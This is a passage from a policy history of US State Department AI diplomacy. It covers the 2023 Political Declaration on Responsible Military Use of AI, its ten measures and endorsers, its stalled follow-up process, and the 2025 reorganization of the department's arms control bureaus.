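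NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, took a different view of published weights. In 2024 it found too little evidence to justify restricting them and recommended that the government collect more before acting. It also concluded that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively, which is close to what Gladstone had said about preparedness.

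In 2025 Edouard Harris wrote that he and his coauthors had met strong resistance "behind the scenes" to printing words such as "extinction" and "AGI" in the report. He did not say who had resisted, and both words appear in the published summary. He added that in 2023 it was hard to find even one official who took AGI seriously, but that by 2025 whole offices did. He has an interest in describing his audience as growing, but his account fits the brothers' earlier difficulty in finding any office that would take responsibility.

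ISN spent more on AI after the report. The fund that had advertised the 2022 study offered $2 million through the U.S. Department of State's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development*, with applications due on May 31, 2024. The subject is close to Gladstone's warning about stolen models, but there is no evidence that the report prompted the offer. Later that year the fund offered $4 million through the U.S. Department of State's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*. Such models predict how molecules behave, so they can help chemists design medicines or poisons.

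Another ISN office offered up to $30 million to help partner countries protect sensitive technologies, with applications due in January 2025 (U.S. Department of State's *Build Partner Capabilities to Protect Critical Advanced and Emerging Technologies*). That was 120 times the maximum award for the AI risk study. These offers show what officials were prepared to fund, but do not prove that the department paid out the full sums. All three offers mainly concerned keeping dangerous technology from other people, and none had loss of control as its stated subject.

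Gladstone continued to work for the government. In June 2025 it won an Air Force contract worth up to $5 million to modernize flight testing with AI, according to Federal Compass' *Flight Test Modernization Using Artificial Intelligence*. The company was the only bidder. The contract is consistent with the strict limits Gladstone had proposed on AI development, which targeted the most powerful models and left ordinary uses alone.

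### Nuclear command and the secretary's advisory board

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a California research group, also advised the State Department. It recommended confidence-building measures for AI in nuclear command, control and communications, according to its comments to the White House on the Trump administration's AI plan (IST, 2025). Those systems include the sensors that warn leaders of an attack and the networks that carry their orders. AI could sort warning data faster than people can, but it could also make a false alarm like the Soviet one of 1983 more convincing. A government that suspects its rival has automated part of the launch decision may put its own forces on higher alert.

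To reduce that suspicion, nuclear powers could tell each other which decisions they reserve for people, or agree to report serious failures of warning systems. These measures fit the traditional work of the arms control offices better than licensing American AI companies does. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but no public record connects their statement with IST's advice.

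Under Secretary Bonnie Jenkins, who led the T family under Biden, also asked the secretary's International Security Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, to study AI. The board treated AI as both a danger and a tool for American agencies. Its advice had seven headings, including autonomous weapons, biological and chemical threats, exports, and uses of AI in intelligence. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal management, the board's advice on nuclear weapons was to work with American intelligence agencies to expand the strategy for nonproliferation and deterrence.

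### What paying for a study shows

A government office can commission a study because it is worried, lacks expertise, or wants support for a policy it already favors. ISN's 2022 notice is good evidence of worry, since it came before most of Washington was paying attention to AI. But $250,000 is a small sum for a department, and the Harrises describe only a receptive team, not a bureau with a settled view.

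ISN probably paid for outside research mainly because it lacked expertise in AI. Its specialists knew weapons and export rules, and a small contract was a quick way to learn what AI companies were doing. The contract also carried little political risk. ISN didn't need Circular 175 clearance, which applies to negotiations with other governments, so it could pay for a proposal that the Pentagon or the White House might have blocked as official policy. The disclaimer on the first page also let the department distance itself from the proposal.

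The Gladstone report therefore fails the first test of restraint. Its plan would have bound the United States, but the office that paid for the report never publicly argued for the plan, so the Pentagon had no position to oppose and a new president had none to keep. ISN's funding offer on molecular models outlasted a change of president. In 2026 the merged Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation advertised *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models* again, with the same $4 million and applications due on July 21. Preventing the spread of chemical and biological weapons had support under both Biden and Trump, and researchers who can describe an AI danger in those terms have a better chance of finding a partner at the bureau than those who want limits on American AI.

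## 2023: the text of the Political Declaration and what it asks of armed forces

While ISN was paying for its study of advanced AI, AVC, the State Department's other arms control bureau, was working on rules for the AI that armed forces already use. Under Secretary Bonnie Jenkins launched the Declaration in The Hague on February 16, 2023. The United States then negotiated the wording with other governments and issued a revised text that November. Its ten measures cover matters such as legal review, training and testing, and nearly all repeat rules the Pentagon had already given its own forces.

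### Who wrote it

beSpacific's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) lists AVC as the publisher. The content came largely from the Pentagon. Penn Global's *Rules of Engagement*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania, credits the text to Michael Horowitz, a Penn political scientist who was then a deputy assistant secretary of defense. The university has some reason to play up its own professor. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, credit a larger group of civilians and officers in both departments, along with allies. Both men worked at the Pentagon, and Shawn Steene helped develop the text. Neither account reveals which passages State's diplomats wrote.

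The Declaration's wording appears to draw on Pentagon policy. In February 2020 the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI, requiring its systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The reliability principle calls for "explicit, well-defined uses", a phrase that also appears in the Declaration. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, describes the Declaration as an international version of the Pentagon's and NATO's principles. In 2023 State's arms control officials were asking other countries to adopt the American military's own rules, whereas in 1962 ACDA had drafted a test ban that the Joint Chiefs opposed.

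### The launch in The Hague

The Netherlands and South Korea had organized the first REAIM summit, on responsible AI in the military domain. Fifty-seven governments, including China's, backed a general "call to action" there. The United States backed it too and released its own, more detailed text on the last day. Jenkins told the summit that her government favored "responsible speed", meaning that armies should adopt AI while taking care to use it safely and lawfully.

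Officials from both departments had briefed reporters the day before. According to Defense One's *US Woos Other Nations for Military-AI Ethics Pact* (2023), a defense official contrasted the American approach with "the more opaque policies of countries like Russia and China". A State Department official wanted support from Asia and Latin America as well as NATO. The Declaration was therefore both an attempt to set common rules and a way to make rivals look secretive.

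Perry World House (2026), the Penn research center that Horowitz directs, cites an American hope to define "irresponsible state behavior" in "far more granular detail" than the summit's document. The Declaration is more detailed, but it lists good practices without identifying which conduct would be irresponsible.

In April, CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) called the declaration a "unilateral statement" that needed allies. No other government had publicly endorsed it by the autumn. On November 1, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 31 other countries had endorsed a revised version.

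### The ten measures

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reproduces the November text in *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The Declaration covers any military use of machines for tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. Steene and Jenks note that this includes payroll and recruiting software as well as weapons.

The measures address "States" and include no reporting form, so this table lists the people and evidence a government would most naturally choose.

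| Measure | What it asks | Who would act | How a state could show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adopt and implement principles for responsible military AI | Defense ministry | Publish the order that adopts them |
| B | Take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to keep use lawful; consider using AI to protect civilians | Military lawyers, commanders | Describe its legal reviews and law-of-war training |
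| C | Oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence" systems, including weapons | Senior officials | Name the officials who must approve a system |
| D | Take "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias" | Developers, testers | Explain how it looks for bias and what it corrected |
| E | Exercise "appropriate care" in development, deployment and use | "Relevant personnel" | Publish instructions to staff and the penalties for ignoring them |
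| F | Keep methods, data sources and documents that its own defense staff can understand and audit | Developers, contractors | Describe its audits, leaving out secret details |
| G | Train people to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias | Anyone who uses a system or approves its use | Publish course outlines and the number of people trained |
| H | Give each system "explicit, well-defined uses" and design it for them | Program managers, engineers | Show a written statement of permitted uses |
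| I | Test safety, security and effectiveness throughout a system's life | Testers | Publish test standards and rules for retesting after updates |
| J | Install safeguards against failure, such as a way to shut the system down | Engineers, operators | Report shutdown drills and failures |

Automation bias, in measure G, is people's tendency to trust a machine's advice without thinking it through.

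The Pentagon's online Responsible AI Toolkit, which guides officials through applying the department's ethical principles, offers a practical way to demonstrate compliance. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the toolkit's chief architect, presented it to the endorsing governments in March 2024. He said afterward that countries needed tests and measurements "so you can actually demonstrate how you are following the principles" (Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024)). A government that used such a tool would have records to show, but the Declaration does not require it to share them with anyone.

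### What the qualifiers allow

Six of the ten measures contain "appropriate" or "appropriately". Steene and Jenks defend the word as a way to match effort to danger, since a missile needs stricter testing than a payroll program. That is reasonable in a text with such a wide scope. But each government decides for itself what is appropriate, so an outsider would find it hard to prove that any government had fallen short.

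Some qualifiers have narrower purposes. Measure D covers only "unintended" bias because an army may want software to favor some candidates for promotion, such as those who speak a foreign language. The measure uses "minimize" because nobody can remove all bias. Under measure F, only a country's "relevant defense personnel" need to be able to audit a system. Steene and Jenks confirm that the drafters did not mean to give outsiders access.

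Measure C covers senior officials' oversight of development and deployment but not of use. A minister could therefore approve a targeting system once and leave every later decision about it to commanders. Steene and Jenks point out that measures B, E and G deal with use, but none of them requires a senior official to be involved.

### Legal character

The Declaration is political, so it adds no legal duties, but existing law still applies. An army that unlawfully kills civilians with the help of AI violates the law of war whether or not its government endorsed the Declaration.

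The ten measures describe what states "should" do. In a closing list, the endorsing states make a firmer promise that they "will" implement the measures, announce their commitment, release "appropriate information" about their progress and continue to meet. The promise is still political, with no deadline and no body to check the results.

The US role in the Declaration also depended on the administration in office. By 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* was describing the Declaration's work to help other armed forces as "previously done".

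### What changed between February and November

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists all twelve practices in the February version. The drafters later cut the one on nuclear weapons, moved the one on continued discussions to the closing commitments, and rewrote most of the other ten.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
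| Nuclear weapons | Human control of all actions critical to decisions on their use | No mention |
| Human judgment | Care must include "appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" only |
| Principles | Adopt, publish and implement them | Adopt and implement them |
| Senior oversight | Covers "all" high-consequence systems | "All" removed |
| Shutting systems down | Design systems so that people can deactivate them | Deactivation is one example of a safeguard |
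| Exports | Discuss how to apply the practices to exports of military AI | No mention |
| Audits | Methods and data must be auditable | They must also be transparent to defense staff |
| Training | Understand what the system can and cannot do | Also reduce automation bias |
| Civilians | No separate provision | Consider using AI to protect them better |

In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), Michael Depp, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, considers most of the changes between the February and November texts improvements or very minor. He is right about audits and training but overlooks some of the losses. Under the February text, governments were to build systems that people could switch off, while the November text allows a different safeguard instead. The measure on care also no longer mentions human judgment, though measure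 G still calls for trained people to make "context-informed judgments".

Depp also writes that the drafters abandoned the promise to keep talking, but they kept it among the closing commitments, without the part about exports. That part asked only for discussion, but it would have raised the question of whether a seller should insist on careful use by the buyer. The question concerns the T family directly because one of its bureaus handles American arms sales.

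### The missing sentence on nuclear weapons

The February text called for "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends human control beyond the launch order to the analysis of warning data that a president would rely on before giving it.

Defense One described the sentence as one of the Declaration's key aspects, and the journal note called it the only significant innovation. Although it was new to a text addressed to all armed forces, the United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment at a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in 2022, and the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of that year contained similar language.

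Depp gives the only detailed explanation for the sentence's removal. He says many of the governments Washington hoped to recruit had no nuclear weapons and feared that agreeing to limits on how others used them would make the weapons seem legitimate. He does not name an official who said so, and Steene and Jenks do not mention the sentence in their commentary. His account is plausible because Austria and New Zealand, which both belong to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, endorsed the Declaration.

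If Depp is right, the Pentagon did not remove the sentence. American policy already required human control, so the United States had nothing to lose by keeping the sentence or cutting it. The cut mattered more for other nuclear powers, which could now endorse the Declaration without promising anything about their nuclear forces.

Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, suggested a separate commitment among nuclear powers and thought it could be "an easy win". Depp proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council negotiate it, although he expected Russia to resist. Human control of nuclear decisions returned in the document from the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul, which China declined to sign, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later, Biden and Xi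 Jinping jointly affirmed the principle.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon had reissued its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons three weeks before the summit. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) reproduces the text. The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can choose their own targets, from semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has chosen.

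The Pentagon's revised directive keeps the original requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator. The military must also test weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat them.

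Most autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval.

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering must approve, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review.
2. Before the military puts the weapon into service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve again, joined by the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. By then testers must have shown that it works as intended and that operators can control it.

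Semi-autonomous weapons and certain defenses that an operator supervises, such as a ship's system for shooting down a mass of incoming missiles, are exempt from these reviews. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The directive also does not cover cyber weapons, mines or systems that are not weapons.

The 2023 revision added the five ethical principles and clarified which weapons need review. DoD ManTech reported that a defense official called it "a clarification, not a major change". The revision still does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023), an advocacy group that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, could not identify any weapon known to have gone through the senior review as of 2019. In January 2023, an official declined to say whether any had since. The procedure is demanding as written, but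 outsiders cannot tell how often officials use it or whether they have ever rejected a weapon.

The directive sets stricter rules for autonomous weapons than the Declaration does, because it names the officials who must approve them and sets out what those officials must verify. The Declaration is broader because it has no exception for cyber weapons and also covers software that only gives advice.

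Even the Declaration's broader coverage added little for the United States. The 2020 ethical principles already applied to all of the Pentagon's AI and called for care, steps against bias, auditable methods, testing and the ability to deactivate a system. The law-of-war program already required training and ways to report violations. The Declaration extended senior oversight to dangerous systems other than weapons, and it named automation bias, which the 2020 principles do not mention. The clearest additions were the promises to other governments to release information and continue the discussions. The Pentagon could keep all of these promises without giving up or delaying any weapon.

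### An AI tool that proposes targets

The Declaration covers intelligence software that helps designate targets, such as the American Project Maven and the Israeli Gospel, as Breaking Defense noted in March 2024. Suppose an army wants software that searches drone video for mobile rocket launchers and sends a list of suspected ones to an intelligence officer. A commander then decides which to strike.

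The army would first write down what the software is for, under measure H. The statement might limit the software to finding launchers in open country by daylight and rule out using it to identify people. Military lawyers would review that use under measure B. Because a mistake could kill civilians, measure C would call for a senior official to oversee the project.

Under measure F, the developers would record where the training video came from and how they labeled it, so that the army's own auditors could check their work. Under measure D, they would also look for bias. For example, if most of the training video showed one region's trucks, the software might mistake another region's farm vehicles for launchers.

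Measure I requires tests on video that the developers did not use in training. If the drones film 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are launchers, the software might find 45 of the launchers but also flag 1 percent of the other 9,950 vehicles, or about 100. It would have labeled about 99 percent of the vehicles correctly, but fewer than one in three of the vehicles it flagged would be launchers.

Officers who had heard only the figure of 99 percent might approve the whole list. Under measure G, the army would have to teach them what the results mean, and under measure E they would have to take appropriate care, perhaps by checking each suspected launcher against another source. Measure J would call for a safeguard, such as a rule to switch the software off if false alarms suddenly increased. The army would test the software again after any major update.

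An army that followed the Declaration would still have wide discretion. The Declaration sets no maximum rate of false alarms and no minimum time for a person to examine each suggested target. A commander could approve dozens of targets in an hour if the attacks complied with the law of war. The army could also use the same kind of software to propose people as targets, if it had documented that use and tested the software for it. It would not have to tell the public or the enemy that the software existed.

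The American directive would add little here. Software that only suggests targets to an operator can be part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which needs no senior review, and a tool that is not part of a weapon falls outside the directive. If engineers later connected the software to a drone that attacked the listed vehicles by itself, the combined system would normally need both rounds of approval.

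### A common standard or a substitute for a treaty

Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the best case for the Declaration. The UN talks dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons, and the Bletchley Declaration, an AI safety statement from November 2023, left out military uses. Most military AI therefore had no international standard. Kahn worries that software may work well in tests but fail in combat, and that an enemy may mistake the failure for a deliberate attack. Careful testing makes such failures less likely even if only one side does it.

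Kahn calls the Declaration a confidence-building measure. The term fits only loosely, because the text does not require advance notice or any exchange of data, and only the government that owns a system can audit it. A rival would have to take that government's word that it had tested its software. The Declaration could fit the term better if governments published their test standards as part of their promise to release "appropriate information."

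Horowitz argued that the norms were "things that all countries should be able to get behind" (Breaking Defense). Broad agreement was easier because the measures required little of a careful army. They could still matter to countries that were buying military AI for the first time and had no rules of their own. Depp's warning applies better to the United States. He wrote that talking only to governments that already agree is "simply writing down an existing norm".

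Critics objected from the first day. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) described the text as a positive signal but an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. Ousman Noor of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and accused Washington of trying to undermine a treaty. Most governments in the Geneva talks wanted a binding agreement, but opponents such as the United States could block one. In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to conclude a treaty by 2026.

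A State Department official denied that the Declaration was meant to bypass the UN talks, and the Declaration's closing commitments are "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere. The United States had resisted a treaty for years before 2023, so the Declaration did not cause the deadlock. A government could also endorse the Declaration and still want a treaty. Austria, which had proposed treaty negotiations in 2018, endorsed it and agreed to lead some of the follow-up work.

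The critics' better argument is that the Declaration let the United States present itself as a leader on military AI without changing its position in Geneva. In May 2023 the United States joined six allies there in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons that mainly restated existing law. State's arms control officials asked their own government to accept the same rules as everyone else, a weak form of mutual restraint. But the Pentagon had already adopted nearly all of those rules and helped write the text, so the diplomats had no military objection to overcome.

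## 2023–2025: which states endorsed the Declaration and what they did next

By the end of 2024, 58 governments had endorsed the Declaration. They included Israel, Ukraine and most NATO members, but not China, Russia or India. The endorsers held one general meeting, in March 2024, and formed three working groups, which do not appear to have published anything. The process stopped after the change of administration in January 2025. The United States does not seem to have said since then whether it still endorses the Declaration.

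### Counting the endorsers

Published totals of endorsing states often differ by one because some leave out the United States. The State Department's release of November 13, 2023 named 45 countries that had joined the United States, making 46 endorsers in all. The reporter Amber Wang used the figure of 45.

Steene and Jenks count 32 endorsers on November 1, when Vice President Harris announced the first endorsements, but DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* (2023) counts 31. Neither explains the difference. Vergun's article for the Pentagon's news service, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023), reports 47 endorsers by November 22. The additional country may be the Dominican Republic, which Depp lists among the new endorsers but which is not in the November 13 release.

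Growth then slowed. In January 2024 Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official whom his university credits with the text, counted 51 endorsing states, including the United States, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration*. The total was 53 by mid-March, according to Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out ‘responsible AI’* (2024). One more government endorsed the text at the general meeting, according to *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI in the* (2024) by CISSM, the University of Maryland center that co-hosted the meeting.

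In October 2024, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks said that "almost 60" states had endorsed the Declaration (DefenseScoop, *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'*, 2024). The most recent exact figure is 58 at the end of December 2024, from the yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm (Palayer and Bruun, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025).

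### Who joined

A State Department official's claim to Breaking Defense that the endorsers were not a "US-NATO 'usual suspects' list" was only partly true. Of the 45 partners the department named in November 2023, 28 were NATO allies, and Sweden joined the alliance four months later. Thirty-six were in Europe or on its edges, counting Türkiye, Cyprus, Georgia and Armenia. The other nine were Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco. The list included no Latin American country, although the department had wanted support from the region.

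Later endorsers made the group more varied. They included New Zealand, Bahrain, Panama, Ethiopia, Ukraine and Israel.

The endorsers also differed widely in what their armed forces could do with AI. Wang counted ten of them among the leading countries in AI development, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea. Ukraine had tried AI-guided attack drones in combat. San Marino, with about 34,000 people, and Malawi, one of the world's poorest countries, were at the other extreme. The State Department official said that less wealthy countries could "get ahead of the issue" by learning about the rules before they bought military AI. That aim was sensible, but it would take several years of training and advice.

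### Who stayed out

Israel and Ukraine were missing from the November 2023 list. DailyAI guessed that they had held back because they were using AI in their wars. Ukraine had endorsed the Declaration by March 2024, while its war continued. Israel was still absent that month, according to The Blaze, but by October DefenseScoop had used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to identify it as a later endorser. Using AI in combat evidently did not prevent either government from endorsing the text.

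Israel refused to endorse the document from the REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024. Unlike the final Declaration, the Seoul document covered human control of nuclear weapons. Israel has never confirmed that it has such weapons, so the nuclear passage may have been an obstacle, but Palayer and Bruun report no official reason.

China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and India never endorsed the Declaration. Brazil and Saudi Arabia had not endorsed it by March 2024 either. Few of these governments have directly explained why.

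- China recommended working through the United Nations when the United States presented its text in The Hague, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. Washington had also presented the text as a contrast to China's "opaque" policies, which gave Beijing another reason to stay out.
- Russia gave its reasons for opposing a 2024 UN resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had written. It objected that the resolution used unclear terms, reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states and could draw attention away from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. These objections would apply at least as well to a text that came from Washington.
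- India also refused the Seoul document. Breaking Defense remarked on its absence from the Declaration, after years of American courtship on defense, but reported no Indian explanation.

The Blaze quoted a critic who called the endorsers "a hodgepodge of nations" and said that the countries whose military AI should cause the most worry were absent. The criticism was fair about the rivals American forces are most likely to face, none of which had endorsed the Declaration. It was less fair as a general description, because the endorsers included Israel and Ukraine, which were using military AI in major wars.

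### What an endorser promised

A government endorses the Declaration by making its commitment public, and no organization checks whether it then follows the ten measures. Endorsers agree to report on their progress, keep meeting, and promote the measures to other governments. They may also refine the measures or add new ones. They could have restored the wording on human judgment that the drafters had removed, but there is no public sign that anyone tried.

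The Declaration has no way to remove a government that ignores its measures. The 58 endorsements therefore show how much diplomatic support the United States gathered, but not how many armies changed their practice.

Some governments valued endorsing the Declaration for its own sake. Paul Robards, an Australian defense official, told DefenseScoop that signing up was part of his country's "commitment to building trust with our partners and allies".

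### The meeting in Maryland

The State and Defense departments organized the first general meeting at the University of Maryland on March 19 and 20, 2024. It drew 161 people from 60 countries, in person or online. Breaking Defense reported that 46 of the countries, including the United States, were endorsers and 14 were observers. Eight of the 54 endorsers were therefore absent.

Delegations included diplomats, military officers and staff from national science agencies. A State Department official said that even the invitation had been useful, because each government had to decide which agency was responsible for military AI. That is a modest result, but it matters for governments where no one had yet taken on the subject.

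Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary who ran ADS (formerly AVC), opened the meeting, and Madeline Mortelmans, an acting assistant secretary of defense, closed it. Much of the agenda came from the Pentagon's approach to AI, and Stewart called the Defense Department's experience "invaluable". On the first day, Breaking Defense amended its earlier article to clarify that the Declaration was an initiative of the whole government, not just the State Department.

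The delegates discussed unintended bias several times, according to CISSM. Biased data could lead software to mistake civilians for combatants. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, raised the related problem that even the developers of the most advanced models cannot fully explain their outputs. An army could meet the Declaration's standard for audits and still not know why its software had flagged a particular vehicle.

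The sessions were closed to the public. Stewart argued that governments needed a place to discuss their difficulties with each other, since REAIM included activists and the UN included every country. Officials probably speak more frankly about failed tests in private, but the closed sessions left outsiders with no way to judge whether the endorsers were making progress.

### Three working groups

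The State Department wanted a general meeting every year, with a different endorser as host each time. Between meetings, smaller groups would hold workshops and war games and report what they had learned. The delegates formed three such groups in Maryland and planned to meet again in 2025.

| Group | Chairs | Measures | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | H, I, J | Defined uses, testing, and safeguards such as a way to shut a system down |
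| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | E, F, G | Appropriate care, auditable documents, and training |
| Oversight | Austria | B, C, D | Legal reviews, approval by senior officials, and unintended bias |

Measure A, which asks armed forces to adopt principles in general, had no group of its own. The United States chose the most technical subjects because, Mortelmans said, it had a "particular comparative advantage" there. Austria, a leading supporter of a treaty on autonomous weapons, led the group on legal reviews.

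The closest thing to a published product is *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (2024), which Leah West, a Canadian law professor and former army officer, wrote to support Canada's leadership of the accountability group. Canada's defense department partly funded the paper. West tries to define the "appropriate care" that measure E requires, a phrase with no settled meaning in the law of war.

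West describes an old disagreement between the many governments and advocacy groups that want "meaningful human control" over weapons and the United States, which prefers "appropriate human judgment". The United States argues that someone can have complete control of a weapon and still use it badly. West is not surprised that the Declaration avoids both terms, because it was trying to build consensus. This is another possible explanation for why the November text dropped the February text's reference to "human judgment".

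West argues that a commander exercises appropriate care by making a conscious decision about a particular use of a system. The commander must know what the system does, have trained on it, understand the target and its surroundings, and follow the law of war. She concludes that existing law can hold commanders and governments responsible for what an AI system does, so commanders need predictable systems, training and discipline more than new law. She advises Canada to write or adapt military doctrine to provide all three.

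Her definition is clearer than the Declaration's text but, like the Declaration, it sets no minimum time for each decision. The paper is also one scholar's advice to one government, and the accountability group is not known to have adopted it.

On October 29, 2024, the endorsers presented their work at an event at the United Nations called "Delivering Concrete Solutions". The event's description on UN Web TV mentions exchanges between experts, shared practices and help for other countries, but no finished standard or guide.

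### Did any army change its rules?

South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands told the Maryland meeting how they were developing policies to carry out the measures. CISSM's account does not describe those policies, and neither it nor the other published accounts of the Declaration name a directive, order or purchasing rule that an endorser changed because of it. Armies may have revised internal instructions without announcing it, and finding out would require searching the military regulations of dozens of countries. Still, the endorsers had promised to release information about their progress, so the lack of public examples counts against them.

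In many cases, a change in policy would be hard to trace to the Declaration because NATO members had adopted similar principles in 2021. Steene and Jenks point out that the Declaration's measure on unintended bias is very close to NATO's. An ally that tested its software for bias in 2024 could have been following either text.

In its 2025 submission to the UN secretary-general, *Canada's Views on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Canada supports accountability, reliability and human oversight. It also hopes that future UN resolutions will address automation bias, one of the subjects of the working group it led. The submission does not mention the Declaration, so it is unclear whether Canada was bringing ideas from the group to the UN or restating what it already believed.

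### After January 2025

Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, a February 2026 analysis by outside experts, states that the Declaration's process "stopped" with the change of administration. Consistent with this, SIPRI's review of 2025, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), mentions the Declaration only as one of the initiatives listed in a UN report and describes no meeting of its endorsers. The second general meeting planned for 2025 apparently never took place.

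The State Department has archived its releases about the launch and the Maryland meeting along with the previous administration's other material on its 2021–2025 website, so the move does not amount to a withdrawal. Bruun and colleagues still cite the Declaration's text at an address on the department's main site, but this does not show that anyone there is updating the list of endorsers.

The United States seems to have made no official statement reaffirming or withdrawing its endorsement. The Declaration has no procedure for leaving, so the Trump administration could abandon it without announcing anything. The administration's other decisions suggest little interest. In 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI, having supported an earlier version, and in February 2026 it refused to endorse the document from the REAIM summit in A Coruña. The United States may therefore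 still formally be an endorser, but it has stopped doing the work it promised.

The Declaration thus fails the third test. Continuing it would have required little of the new administration, since the Pentagon had written most of the rules and the next step was a meeting. The officials who had promoted it in public, including Under Secretary Jenkins, Stewart and Horowitz, had served under Biden, and there is no public sign that anyone who remained at State argued for keeping it.

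Four of the five chairs were not American. Any of them could have called another meeting, but none appears to have done so, which suggests that the process depended on American staff and money. Many endorsers continued to work on the subject elsewhere. Of the 45 partners on the November 2023 list, 37 sponsored a 2025 General Assembly resolution that the United States opposed. The resolution, which passed by 167 votes to 5, called for three days of informal talks on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. Brazil, which had not endorsed the Declaration in its first year, also sponsored the resolution.

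Horowitz now hopes that other countries will take over the work. He and Lauren Kahn suggested in a February 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations that the middle powers behind REAIM use its summits to help armed forces adopt AI safely, whether or not the United States and China take part.

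## 2024–2026: the merger of the arms control bureaus and the new Bureau of Emerging Threats

In 2024 four State Department offices shared most of the diplomacy on AI. Two belonged to the T family. ADS, the arms control bureau, ran the Declaration, and ISN, the nonproliferation bureau, paid for research on AI's dangers. Outside the T family, a special envoy for critical and emerging technology, a post the Biden administration had created, coordinated the department's strategy on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP), which opened in 2022, handled cyber and digital diplomacy and reported to the deputy secretary.

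Secretary of State Marco Rubio replaced this arrangement in July 2025, after the Declaration's process had stopped. He merged ADS and ISN into the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation (ACN), created the Bureau of Emerging Threats (ET), and moved CDP to the department's economic side.

### The plan of April 2025

Rubio announced the plan on April 22, 2025, in a department-wide email in which he complained of "bloated bureaucracy that stifles innovation". Kimball reported that Rubio proposed to cut U.S.-based staff by 15 percent and the number of bureaus and offices from 734 to 602. The table shows how the main responsibilities moved.

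| Work | 2024 | Since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control agreements and compliance | ADS, under T | ACN, under T |
| Nonproliferation | ISN, under T | ACN, under T |
| Arms sales and military aid | Political-Military Affairs, under T | No change |
| Security threats from AI and other new technology | Shared by the special envoy, ADS, ISN and CDP | ET, under T |
| Cyber and digital policy | CDP, under the deputy secretary | CDP, under the economic under secretary; ET leads on security threats |
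| Counterterrorism | Its own bureau, outside T | Same bureau, under T |
| Narcotics and law enforcement | Its own bureau, outside T | Same bureau, under T |

The special envoy's office did not appear on the new organization chart. Adam Segal, who runs the digital policy program at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Cybersecurity Dive that the plan would lead to "fragmentation and turf battles over tech policy". Chris Painter, the top American cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, expected security problems to get less attention under an economic official. He pointed out that Congress had written CDP's duties into the defense authorization act for 2023 to improve coordination, and he thought the plan would worsen it.

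Senator Angus King, an independent who co-chaired the commission that first recommended creating CDP, made a similar objection in Nextgov/FCW's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg*. He said that focusing the bureau mainly on economic issues would "diminish its national security authority".

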